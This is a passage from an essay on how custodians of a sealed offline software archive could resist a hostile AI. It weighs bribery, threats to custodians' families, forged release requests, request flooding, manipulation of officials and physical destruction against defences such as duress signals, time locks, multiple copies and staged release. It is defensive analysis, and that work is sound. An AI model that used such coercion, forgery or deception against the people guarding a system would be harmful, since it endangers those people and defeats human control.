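More than half of these people volunteered, many of them by contacting a foreign embassy. An archive that screens incoming messages should therefore also watch for custodians trying to send their own. A custodian might be in debt, angry about her job, or convinced that the AI deserves to win. Even among those who were recruited after 1990, friends or relatives did the recruiting in 41% of cases.

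These data are a limited guide to custodians because they cover only people the authorities identified, and 44% of the most recent group held no security clearance when they began offending. The 209 known offenders are very few compared with the millions of Americans who have held clearances, but a foreign intelligence service could not give each of those millions the attention an AI could give seven custodians.

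Few of the spies became rich. Of the 94 known to have received nothing, about half were caught before they could pass anything on, and another quarter acted out of conviction and didn't ask for money. A custodian also has reason to doubt that a hostile AI would pay her once it had what it wanted. But people can want money for reasons other than what it buys. Herbig cites interviews in which Aldrich Ames, who earned over a million dollars from spying, said the money meant he wasn't a failure. Checking custodians' debts would not reveal that kind of need.

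A custodian might not know whom she was working for. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, gave Tai Shen Kuo secret information about arms sales after Kuo had paid for trips to Las Vegas and offered him a future job. Bergersen thought the information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was sending it to China. An archive's technician might similarly accept a consulting fee from what appeared to be a software company, in return for getting its update approved quickly.

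An archive could make bribes less attractive by paying custodians the amount of any bribe they report and can prove. Reporting would then be safer and more reliable than trusting the AI to pay. This would work for ordinary sums of money, but not if the AI offered a custodian a treatment for their dying child.

### What each defence removes

CertiK recommends several defences for people who hold valuable keys, including separated key holders, delays and code words, but has not tested them. The table shows what these and some related measures would do for an archive.

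| Defence | What it takes from the attacker | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about who holds keys | A list of people to threaten or bribe | Buy the list from an insider |
| Distance between custodians | The chance to seize several with one gang | Hire a gang in each place |
| Delay before opening | A result while the hostages are still captive | Threaten to harm them later |
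| Duress signal | Confidence that a custodian who complies has not raised the alarm | Make her too afraid to use it |
| Protection of families | The easiest source of pressure | Threaten friends, colleagues or the public |
| Visible inability to open the archive | The reason for making the threat | Disbelieve it, or threaten whoever can change the lock |

Keeping custodians' identities secret helps protect them, but the information can leak. French authorities allege that a tax official near Paris sold files on wealthy cryptocurrency owners, including their addresses and holdings, and Chainalysis considers this the most likely cause of the recent attacks. An archive's payroll, travel bookings and medical insurance could reveal who its custodians are. IANA publishes the names of the people who protect the internet's root key, which helps outsiders trust its ceremonies. An archive facing a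 violent opponent would do better to publish its rules but keep the names private. A few independent inspectors could then check that the custodians exist and work for different employers.

If the custodians lived far apart, an AI would have to succeed in several places at nearly the same time. Suppose it had to coerce five custodians in five countries before any of them could warn the others. If each attack succeeded as often as those on cryptocurrency owners in 2024, and independently of the rest, the chance that all five worked would be 0.67⁵, or about 14%. At the 2026 rate it would be 0.1%. These rates are only a rough guide, because they come from attacks in which one person could usually hand over the money alone, but the difference between the two results shows how much depends on the quality of the attackers.

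The Belfast gang needed its hostages for about a day. If the bank's vault had opened only 30 days after a request, the gang would have had to hide and feed them for a month while the police searched. But terrorists have held captives for much longer. An AI might not need captives if it could convince a custodian that it could find and hurt her daughter at any time.

A duress signal lets someone secretly report that she is acting under threat while appearing to comply. For example, a custodian might have two codes that both appear to register her vote, one of which also locks the archive and alerts a response team. An attacker who knows how the system works must not be able to tell the two apart. The alert must travel by a route the AI doesn't control, and custodians need to practise using the signal.

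Even so, a custodian will use the signal only if she thinks it won't get her family killed. Ward and McMullan saw other staff throughout the day, but they did as the gang told them. The response team should therefore be experienced in rescuing hostages and should not rush to the house with sirens on. The locked archive should show the same countdown as usual, which would give the team time to find the hostages before the attacker realised anything was wrong.

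Relatives were the targets in over 40% of the French cases that Chainalysis recorded. Protecting them with one guard at each of seven homes around the clock would take about 30 people working 40-hour weeks, and one guard could not stop an armed gang. It would probably be cheaper to move the families to a guarded place when an incident begins. The families should also agree on how to recognise real police officers, because attackers near Paris posed as police in March 2026 and extorted about $1 million from a couple.

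A threat also has to reach the custodian before it can influence her. If she lives in seclusion, screeners could pass any threat to the police without telling her. This would protect the archive, but it would mean hiding from a mother that someone had kidnapped her child. Custodians should decide whether they accept that before they take the job. A less cruel rule would be to tell her, suspend her vote and have a substitute take her place until her family is safe.

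### Whether people threaten those who cannot yield

The most ambitious of these defences is to make the custodian visibly unable to open the archive, which is supposed to make threats pointless. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a chance q that the custodian can do what he wants, and a chance r that she will give in if she can. If success is worth V to him and he loses c by making the threat, he expects to gain from it only when q × r × V is greater than c, which cannot happen if q is zero.

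When the prize is large, an attacker has reason to threaten a custodian even if there is only a tiny chance that she can comply. Suppose opening the archive is worth 1,000 times the cost of a threat, and a custodian who can comply has a 50% chance of giving in. The threat is worthwhile unless the attacker is at least 99.8% sure that she cannot comply. Physical attacks over cryptocurrency in France illustrate the problem. Chainalysis recorded 19 there in 2025 and 30 in the first half of 2026, although a smaller share of attempts worldwide was succeeding. CertiK suggests that even failed attacks can make sense to organisers when the possible payout is high and hired crews take most of the risk.

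Governments have tested a related idea by refusing to make concessions to kidnappers. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared three groups of countries that differ in how often they give in, and used a statistical model to look for changes in the rate of kidnapping. It found that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

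If these estimates are right, refusing concessions prevents many kidnappings, but fewer than half. An 87% increase implies that about 53 of every 100 kidnappings would have happened without the concessions, and a 64% increase implies 61. Terrorists have continued to kidnap Americans despite the US government's policy of refusing concessions, partly for the publicity.

Other researchers doubt that the policy explains past declines. According to HSToday, a news site on homeland security, kidnappings in Latin America fell because governments destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally. Embassy takeovers declined as embassies were fortified, though governments were also becoming less willing to meet demands. If this is right, an archive would benefit more from strong physical security and hunting down the AI than from a reputation for refusing demands.

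Refusing to pay can also be very dangerous for the hostages. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners kidnapped since 2001 and reports that American hostages were more than twice as likely as the average Western hostage to stay in captivity, die there or be murdered. After a failed raid in 2010, France decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reports that 12 of the 16 French deaths in its database came after that raid. France did not stop paying altogether, and some hostages died because of the rescue attempts, so ransom policy alone may not account for the change. Still, a custodian with a captive relative would have good reason to fear that a firm policy would endanger the relative, even if it protected future hostages.

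Italy tried to make families unable to pay ransoms with a 1991 law that required magistrates to freeze the assets of kidnap victims' close relatives. Ransom kidnappings became rare in the following years, but they had peaked in the 1970s and were already much less common when the law passed. The law also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police and borrow the ransom from friends. Its effect is therefore hard to estimate, and a family with a secret source of money could still pay. A time lock is a better commitment in this respect, because a custodian can't get around it with help from friends.

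### An AI that doubts the lock or wants the archive gone

Deterrence might work better on an AI than on a terrorist group in some ways. The AI would gain nothing from publicity, and every threat would reveal that something hostile still wanted the archive open, which would undermine any attempt to persuade custodians that the danger was over. If even one custodian reported a threat, the others would have strong reason to refuse. A capable AI might also understand the lock well enough to see that threatening a custodian was useless, which a hired gang might not.

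However, the AI may not believe what it reads about the lock. It would know that engineers often leave themselves a secret way in, and that custodians have good reason to exaggerate their helplessness. Publishing the design and letting outside experts inspect it would make the claim more credible, but would also help the AI look for flaws. If making threats involved almost no effort or risk, the AI might threaten custodians just to find out whether the claim was true.

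Having several custodians may also give the AI a reason to carry out a threat. Harming the family of a custodian who has refused can't change her decision, but it could frighten the other six. The custodians would be safer if each really was unable to open the archive, and if a custodian under threat automatically lost her vote.

A custodian's inability to open the archive offers no protection against an AI that wants to prevent a recovery. As with false accusations, silencing three of the seven custodians would be enough to keep the archive shut. The AI could present silence as a much smaller demand, since the custodians would only have to do nothing. If substitutes replaced them, the substitutes' families would need protection as well.

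### Force that needs nobody's consent

An AI might also destroy the archive, even if the custodians could resist persuasion and threats to their families. A fire could ruin the reading machines, and a large enough bomb could bury the mine. Guards might stop a gang, but not an army or a missile.

The AI might convince a minister that the custodians were working for it, and he could then send police with a genuine warrant to seize the site. Guards who opened fire would be killing honest officers. It would be wiser to let the police in, destroy nothing, and warn the other sites that this copy could no longer be trusted.

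Adding copies helps far more than adding guards. If an AI has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, it has a 3% chance of destroying all the copies if there are five and a 0.1% chance if there are ten. If there is only one copy, adding a second halves the risk of losing everything, while guards would have to stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to achieve the same reduction. But if there is a 5% chance that the AI gets a complete list of the sites and can destroy them all, the risk stays at 5% or higher however many copies there are. Nobody should hold such a list, and the sites should not share a builder, insurer or delivery company that could reconstruct it.

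More copies also mean more chances for a false release. If each site has a 2% chance of one, the chance that at least one of ten sites fails is about 18%. The added risk is worth accepting as long as a single failure can't spread. The sites should have separate custodians and no connection to one another, and people rebuilding computers should compare files from several sites before using them. An altered file would then stand out, unless the AI had put it in most of the copies before anyone sealed them.

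A hidden copy is useful only if someone can find it when it's needed. At least two people who don't know each other should be able to locate each site, and somebody should visit every few years to check that the film is still readable. Each visit gives the AI a chance to follow the visitor, so visits should be rare and irregular.

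## Whether strict custodians would block a genuine recovery

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, kept fighting the Second World War on the Philippine island of Lubang until March 1974. He had orders not to surrender. In October 1945 he and three companions saw a leaflet saying that the war had ended on 15 August. They took it for Allied propaganda, partly because people had been shooting at them since that date. Near the end of that year, aircraft dropped a surrender order from a Japanese general, and the men studied it and decided it was fake. In 1952 they dismissed letters and photographs from their families as another trick.

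All these messages were true. One of the men gave himself up in 1950, which made the others more suspicious. Soldiers and police later killed two more. Villagers said the group had killed up to 30 civilians. In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and befriended him, but Onoda said he would stop fighting only if his commanding officer, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, told him to. Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller, flew to Lubang and relieved him of duty in person, and Onoda surrendered the next day.

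Onoda may not have been as deceived as he claimed. Beatrice Trefalt, a scholar of Japan, points out that he had newspapers and a transistor radio, and the ghostwriter of his autobiography later wrote that Onoda had known the war was over. But the reasoning he described is sound up to a point, and a careful custodian would reason the same way. An enemy could have forged the leaflets, the order and the letters, so none of them proved much, but anyone who ignores whatever an enemy could fake will also ignore much true news.

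Taniguchi's visit was hard to fake, but it was possible only because he was still alive and willing to travel 29 years later. Custodians who accepted only one proof of this kind would seldom be fooled, but they might keep the archive shut for decades after people needed it.

The other defences have similar drawbacks. Keeping AI-made material from the custodians also keeps out much of the evidence that honest engineers would send, and a 30-day lock delays a hospital's recovery by 30 days. Suppose each of the seven custodians wrongly refuses a genuine request 20% of the time, independently of the others. Requiring five to agree then blocks 15% of genuine recoveries. Requiring all seven blocks 79%, though it makes false releases very rare if custodians fail independently.

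### How sure the custodians need to be

Let L be the loss from a false release, M the loss from a missed recovery, and p the probability that a request is genuine. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L from releasing and p × M from refusing, so releasing is better when p is greater than L/(L + M).

The earlier threshold of 90% follows from treating a false release as nine times as bad as a missed recovery. If the two are equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%. Nobody can measure either loss precisely, but the custodians could agree on a rough ratio before any incident, when nobody is pressuring them.

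To judge whether a request reaches the threshold, the custodians need to know how often forgeries pass their checks. Suppose one request in 100 is genuine, and the check passes 95% of genuine requests and 0.1% of forgeries. Out of 10,000 requests, 95 of the 100 genuine ones and about 10 of the 9,900 forgeries pass. A request that passes therefore has about a 91% chance of being genuine, just enough for a custodian who requires 90%.

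If forgeries pass 5% of the time, 495 of them get through alongside the same 95 genuine requests, and the probability that a request that passes is genuine falls to about 16%. A custodian who approved every request that passed would be wrong about five times out of six, even though the check stops 95% of forgeries.

Adding more checks can repair this, as the table shows, if each check fails independently of the others.

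| Checks a request must pass | Probability that a request that passes is genuine | Genuine requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One strong check (0.1% of forgeries pass) | 91% | 5% |
| One weak check (5% of forgeries pass) | 16% | 5% |
| Two weak checks | 78% | 10% |
| Three weak checks | 99% | 14% |

Three weak checks catch more forgeries than the strong one, but they also reject nearly three times as many genuine requests. If the AI controls the telephone exchange that all three depend on, a forgery that passes one check will probably pass the others.

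The AI could also defeat the strong check by sending ten times as many forgeries, without improving them. About 99 would pass, and only 49% of the requests that passed would be genuine. Custodians who followed the rule would then refuse everybody, including the 95 genuine applicants, and the AI would have kept the archive shut without deceiving anyone. The archive should therefore limit who can make a request and how often. Requiring each applicant to send a courier would help, because an AI can write a thousand letters much more easily than it can find a thousand couriers.

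The 0.1% is the least certain number in the calculation. To show with 95% confidence that a check lets through fewer than one forgery in 1,000, testers would have to submit about 3,000 forgeries and have none accepted. Even then, the result would cover only forgeries made by humans or by the AI available at the time. Custodians should therefore doubt any calculation that puts them only just above their threshold.

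### Weapons that must always work and never go off by mistake

Nuclear forces have had a version of this problem since the 1950s. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the "always/never" dilemma. According to War on the Rocks, this means the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never without a legal order. A failure to launch resembles a missed recovery, and an unauthorised launch a false release. Feaver and Geers observe in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that many measures meant to secure one requirement put the other at risk.

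One American answer was pre-delegation, in which the president authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to ask him. Up to seven senior commanders held this authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford presidencies. It protected against an attack that killed the president or cut his communications. But each commander had to have everything needed to give a valid order, so he could also have made an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. An archive that gave one custodian emergency powers would have the same flaw, and the AI would only have to convince her that there was an emergency.

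Instructions written in advance can also be badly wrong for the actual emergency. Feaver and Geers describe a plan that provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was killed or could not be found. In 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond to only one of them.

The American submarine force later favored the opposite approach. Holland (1988), a retired rear admiral, wrote that no strategic weapon could be used without a positive command from the president or his successors, so the weapon was useless if communications failed.

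Britain has chosen differently, because it is small enough for one attack to destroy both its government and its means of sending orders. Every new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, saying what to do if that happens. The reported options include retaliating, going to Australia and using the commander's own judgement (Pashby, 2026, *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders*). The government confirmed in August 2026 that it holds information about the options but refused to release it.

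Nobody can change a letter in a safe by persuasion, or forge a new order by imitating the prime minister who wrote it years ago. The difficulty is deciding when to open it. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, says that the commander must first complete a long and exhaustive series of checks. In 1983 one trigger for the procedure was four hours of silence from all British naval transmitters, and losing BBC Radio 4 is reportedly among the later tests. These signs are suited to detecting a bombing attack, but a hostile AI might jam the broadcasts to get a letter opened, or imitate them for years to keep it closed.

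Britain's letters of last resort must work when nobody is left to send a code, so its missiles have no coded locks and each submarine carries everything it needs to launch. Britain accepts a higher risk of unauthorised use so that it can act after a catastrophe, and it relies on the crew to prevent misuse.

The crew may also apply a stricter standard than their orders require. In a reply to Gower, the retired submarine officer Robert Forsyth recalled that he and a fellow officer had agreed not to fire Polaris missiles without positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a gaping hole in the country's security. Forsyth's caution may well have been wise, but it means custodians could privately decide to demand more proof than the archive's rules require, and the public would find out only when a genuine request failed.

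### Seeds from Aleppo

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the same Norwegian archipelago as GitHub's film, stores spare samples for the world's seed banks and has already handled a genuine recovery. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021), the samples stay in sealed boxes, and the institution that sent them can reclaim them at any time by identifying the boxes in a written notice. The ministry then has a year to return them. FAO, the UN's food agency, states that only the depositing institution can withdraw its seeds.

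ICARDA, an agricultural research centre, had its gene bank in Aleppo when the Syrian civil war began. It became the first depositor to ask the Svalbard Global Seed Vault for its seeds back, and in September 2015 the vault sent 38,073 samples to ICARDA's units in Morocco and Lebanon (NordGen, *Annual Progress Report 2015*). ICARDA grew new seed from them and had returned around 14,000 packets to the vault by February 2017 (Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food, *New seeds from Syria to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, 2017). It later withdrew another 52,451 samples, according to the Crop Trust.

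The arrangement works partly because the vault's staff don't have to judge whether a withdrawal is wise. ICARDA owned the seeds and did not need to prove that it had lost access to Aleppo. A recovery archive could copy some of this. It could agree in advance with a hospital network, for example, on which boxes the network may claim and who may sign for them. The custodians would then only have to check the claimant's identity, which is easier than deciding whether the AI is gone.

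But the Svalbard seed vault does not face an enemy who forges requests. ICARDA asked for its seeds to be sent to countries other than the one they had come from. That was reasonable during a war, but a thief would make the same request. The agreement lets the ministry send seeds to a depositor's "successor in title" or to anyone the depositor names. A hostile AI could try to exploit the first provision by inventing a merger, or the second by deceiving one of the depositor's managers. An archive could require depositors to name their successors and delivery addresses before any incident, though a disaster might destroy every location on the list.

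The vault can also be slow and occasionally wrong without doing much harm. A mistaken withdrawal would deprive one depositor of its spare copies. Farmers can usually wait a season for a seed bank to recover, but a hospital could not wait a year for working computers.

### Ways to reduce one error without inviting the other

Several measures can make genuine requests easier to recognise or mistakes less harmful, but each gives the AI something to exploit.

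| Measure | Error it mainly reduces | Opening it gives the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets shared in advance | Both, because forgeries fail and genuine requests pass quickly | Stealing the secrets, or deceiving an official who holds them |
| Meeting in person | False release to an impostor | Sending someone it has honestly convinced, or following the visitor to the site |
| Read-only copies before originals | Missed recovery, because weaker evidence is enough | Studying a copy for flaws, or tampering with it on the way |
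| Staged opening on isolated machines | Missed recovery, while limiting the harm from a false release | Staying hidden until someone connects the machines |
| Successors for dead key holders | Missed recovery | More people to persuade, and a reason to fake or cause a death |
| Rehearsals | Missed recovery | Presenting a real attempt as a drill |

A shared secret can be as simple as two matching sheets of 100 numbered codes, one kept by an official and the other by the custodians. When a request arrives, the custodians pick a number at random, send a courier to ask for that code, and then cross it off. An AI that overheard earlier exchanges would learn nothing useful, and it would have one chance in 100 million of guessing an eight-digit code. Britain uses a more elaborate version for nuclear orders. Gower explains that two officers on the submarine check and decode each order with two separate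 sets of cryptography, which match the sets used by the officers who were with the prime minister.

The right code shows that someone has the sheet, but not that they are well informed or free to refuse. Officials could also lose their sheets in the disaster that makes the archive necessary. Giving copies to several officials would prevent most cases where lost sheets block a genuine recovery, but would give the AI more places to look for a copy.

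Personal meetings don't depend on paper or telephones, and the custodians can ask the visitor questions that only he could answer. They should name several people whose word they would accept, because Onoda chose only one officer and could easily have stayed in the jungle until he died as a result. The visitor should also bring evidence that the custodians can check, because even an honest person may have been deceived.

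A genuine recovery could also fail because too few custodians are available. Suppose a disaster leaves each of the seven with a 30% chance of being dead or out of reach. The chance that at least five remain is only 65%, so about a third of genuine recoveries would fail before anyone had looked at a request. If every custodian has a named successor who independently faces the same 30% risk, the chance of filling at least five positions rises to 98%.

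A report of a death should not be enough to activate a successor, because the AI could fake the report. An archive could require two of the remaining custodians to confirm the death in person, or impose a waiting period if nobody can reach the missing custodian. Feaver and Geers describe a further danger in nuclear command, where communications might return and then fail again, leaving several people who each believe they are president. An archive could avoid similar confusion by ruling that a custodian who reappears does not get her vote back until the incident is over.

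Rehearsals find practical faults, such as the safe that would not open before a root key ceremony, and show whether custodians will approve valid requests. If custodians approved 30 valid practice requests in a row, the archive's operators could be 95% confident that custodians would refuse fewer than about 10% of such requests. At four rehearsals a year, this would take more than seven years.

British submarine crews rehearse launches with separate encryption and dummy information so that no crew can mistake a drill for a real order. An archive should rehearse with a dummy vault and codes that cannot open the real one. Otherwise, the AI could get the real vault opened by announcing an exercise. But people who know they are in a drill may behave differently, so a submarine officer who had privately resolved not to fire could still perform perfectly in every exercise.

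### Copies and changes

Giving people copies and leaving the originals where they are eases the dilemma most. The custodians would make each copy on a machine that has never been on a network, using blank media stored with the archive. They would then hand it over and allow nothing that had left the building back inside.

If the request were false, the AI would have obtained software that was mostly public already. It might learn which programs people planned to rebuild with and search them for flaws. That would be a real loss, but a much smaller one than a corrupted archive. A second copy would teach the AI little more.

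Because L is smaller, the custodians need less certainty. Suppose wrongly releasing a copy is only a tenth as bad as a missed recovery. The threshold is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. A request that passed the weak check above, and was therefore 16% likely to be genuine, would justify releasing a copy but fall far short of the 90% needed to connect the archive to a network. The custodians can therefore help a hospital they are unsure about without first determining whether the AI has gone.

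For a change to the archive, the relative sizes of the losses are reversed. L is very large because a bad file would go into every later copy. M is usually small because people who are rebuilding need the software but seldom need the original altered. If the software has a security hole, an engineer can supply the patch on a separate, clearly labelled disc for recipients to apply to their own copies. If a wrong change is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the custodians should be 99% sure before they allow it.

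People can also recover from a bad copy. If the AI tampers with a disc on its way to a hospital, the damage is limited to the machines that use it, and the custodians can make another disc from an untouched original. They can also give a trusted visitor a printed fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The hospital can then compute the fingerprints from its disc and compare them with the printed ones. It needs a trustworthy machine to do this, because a compromised one could display the fingerprints the staff expect.

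The recipients should start with a few isolated machines. A hospital can run its pharmacy records or a scanner without the internet, so it can get much of the benefit before anyone has to decide whether networks are safe. If those machines work properly for some weeks, engineers can add more, then link them within one building. They should connect buildings last, and only with the strongest evidence.

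Good behaviour in the early stages would be weak evidence that the last stage is safe, because the dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns about could stay inactive on an isolated machine throughout the trial. The staged approach delays this danger and limits how far it can spread at first, and patients get some help in the meantime.

It also suggests what to do if nobody with a valid code ever comes. The custodians could keep their own letter of last resort, to open after a year without contact from any recognised official. A hostile AI could cause a year of silence by cutting the site off, or could wait for one, so the letter should never permit the custodians to connect the archive to anything or change it. It could tell them to make copies, leave the originals sealed, and go out to look for people who can use the copies.
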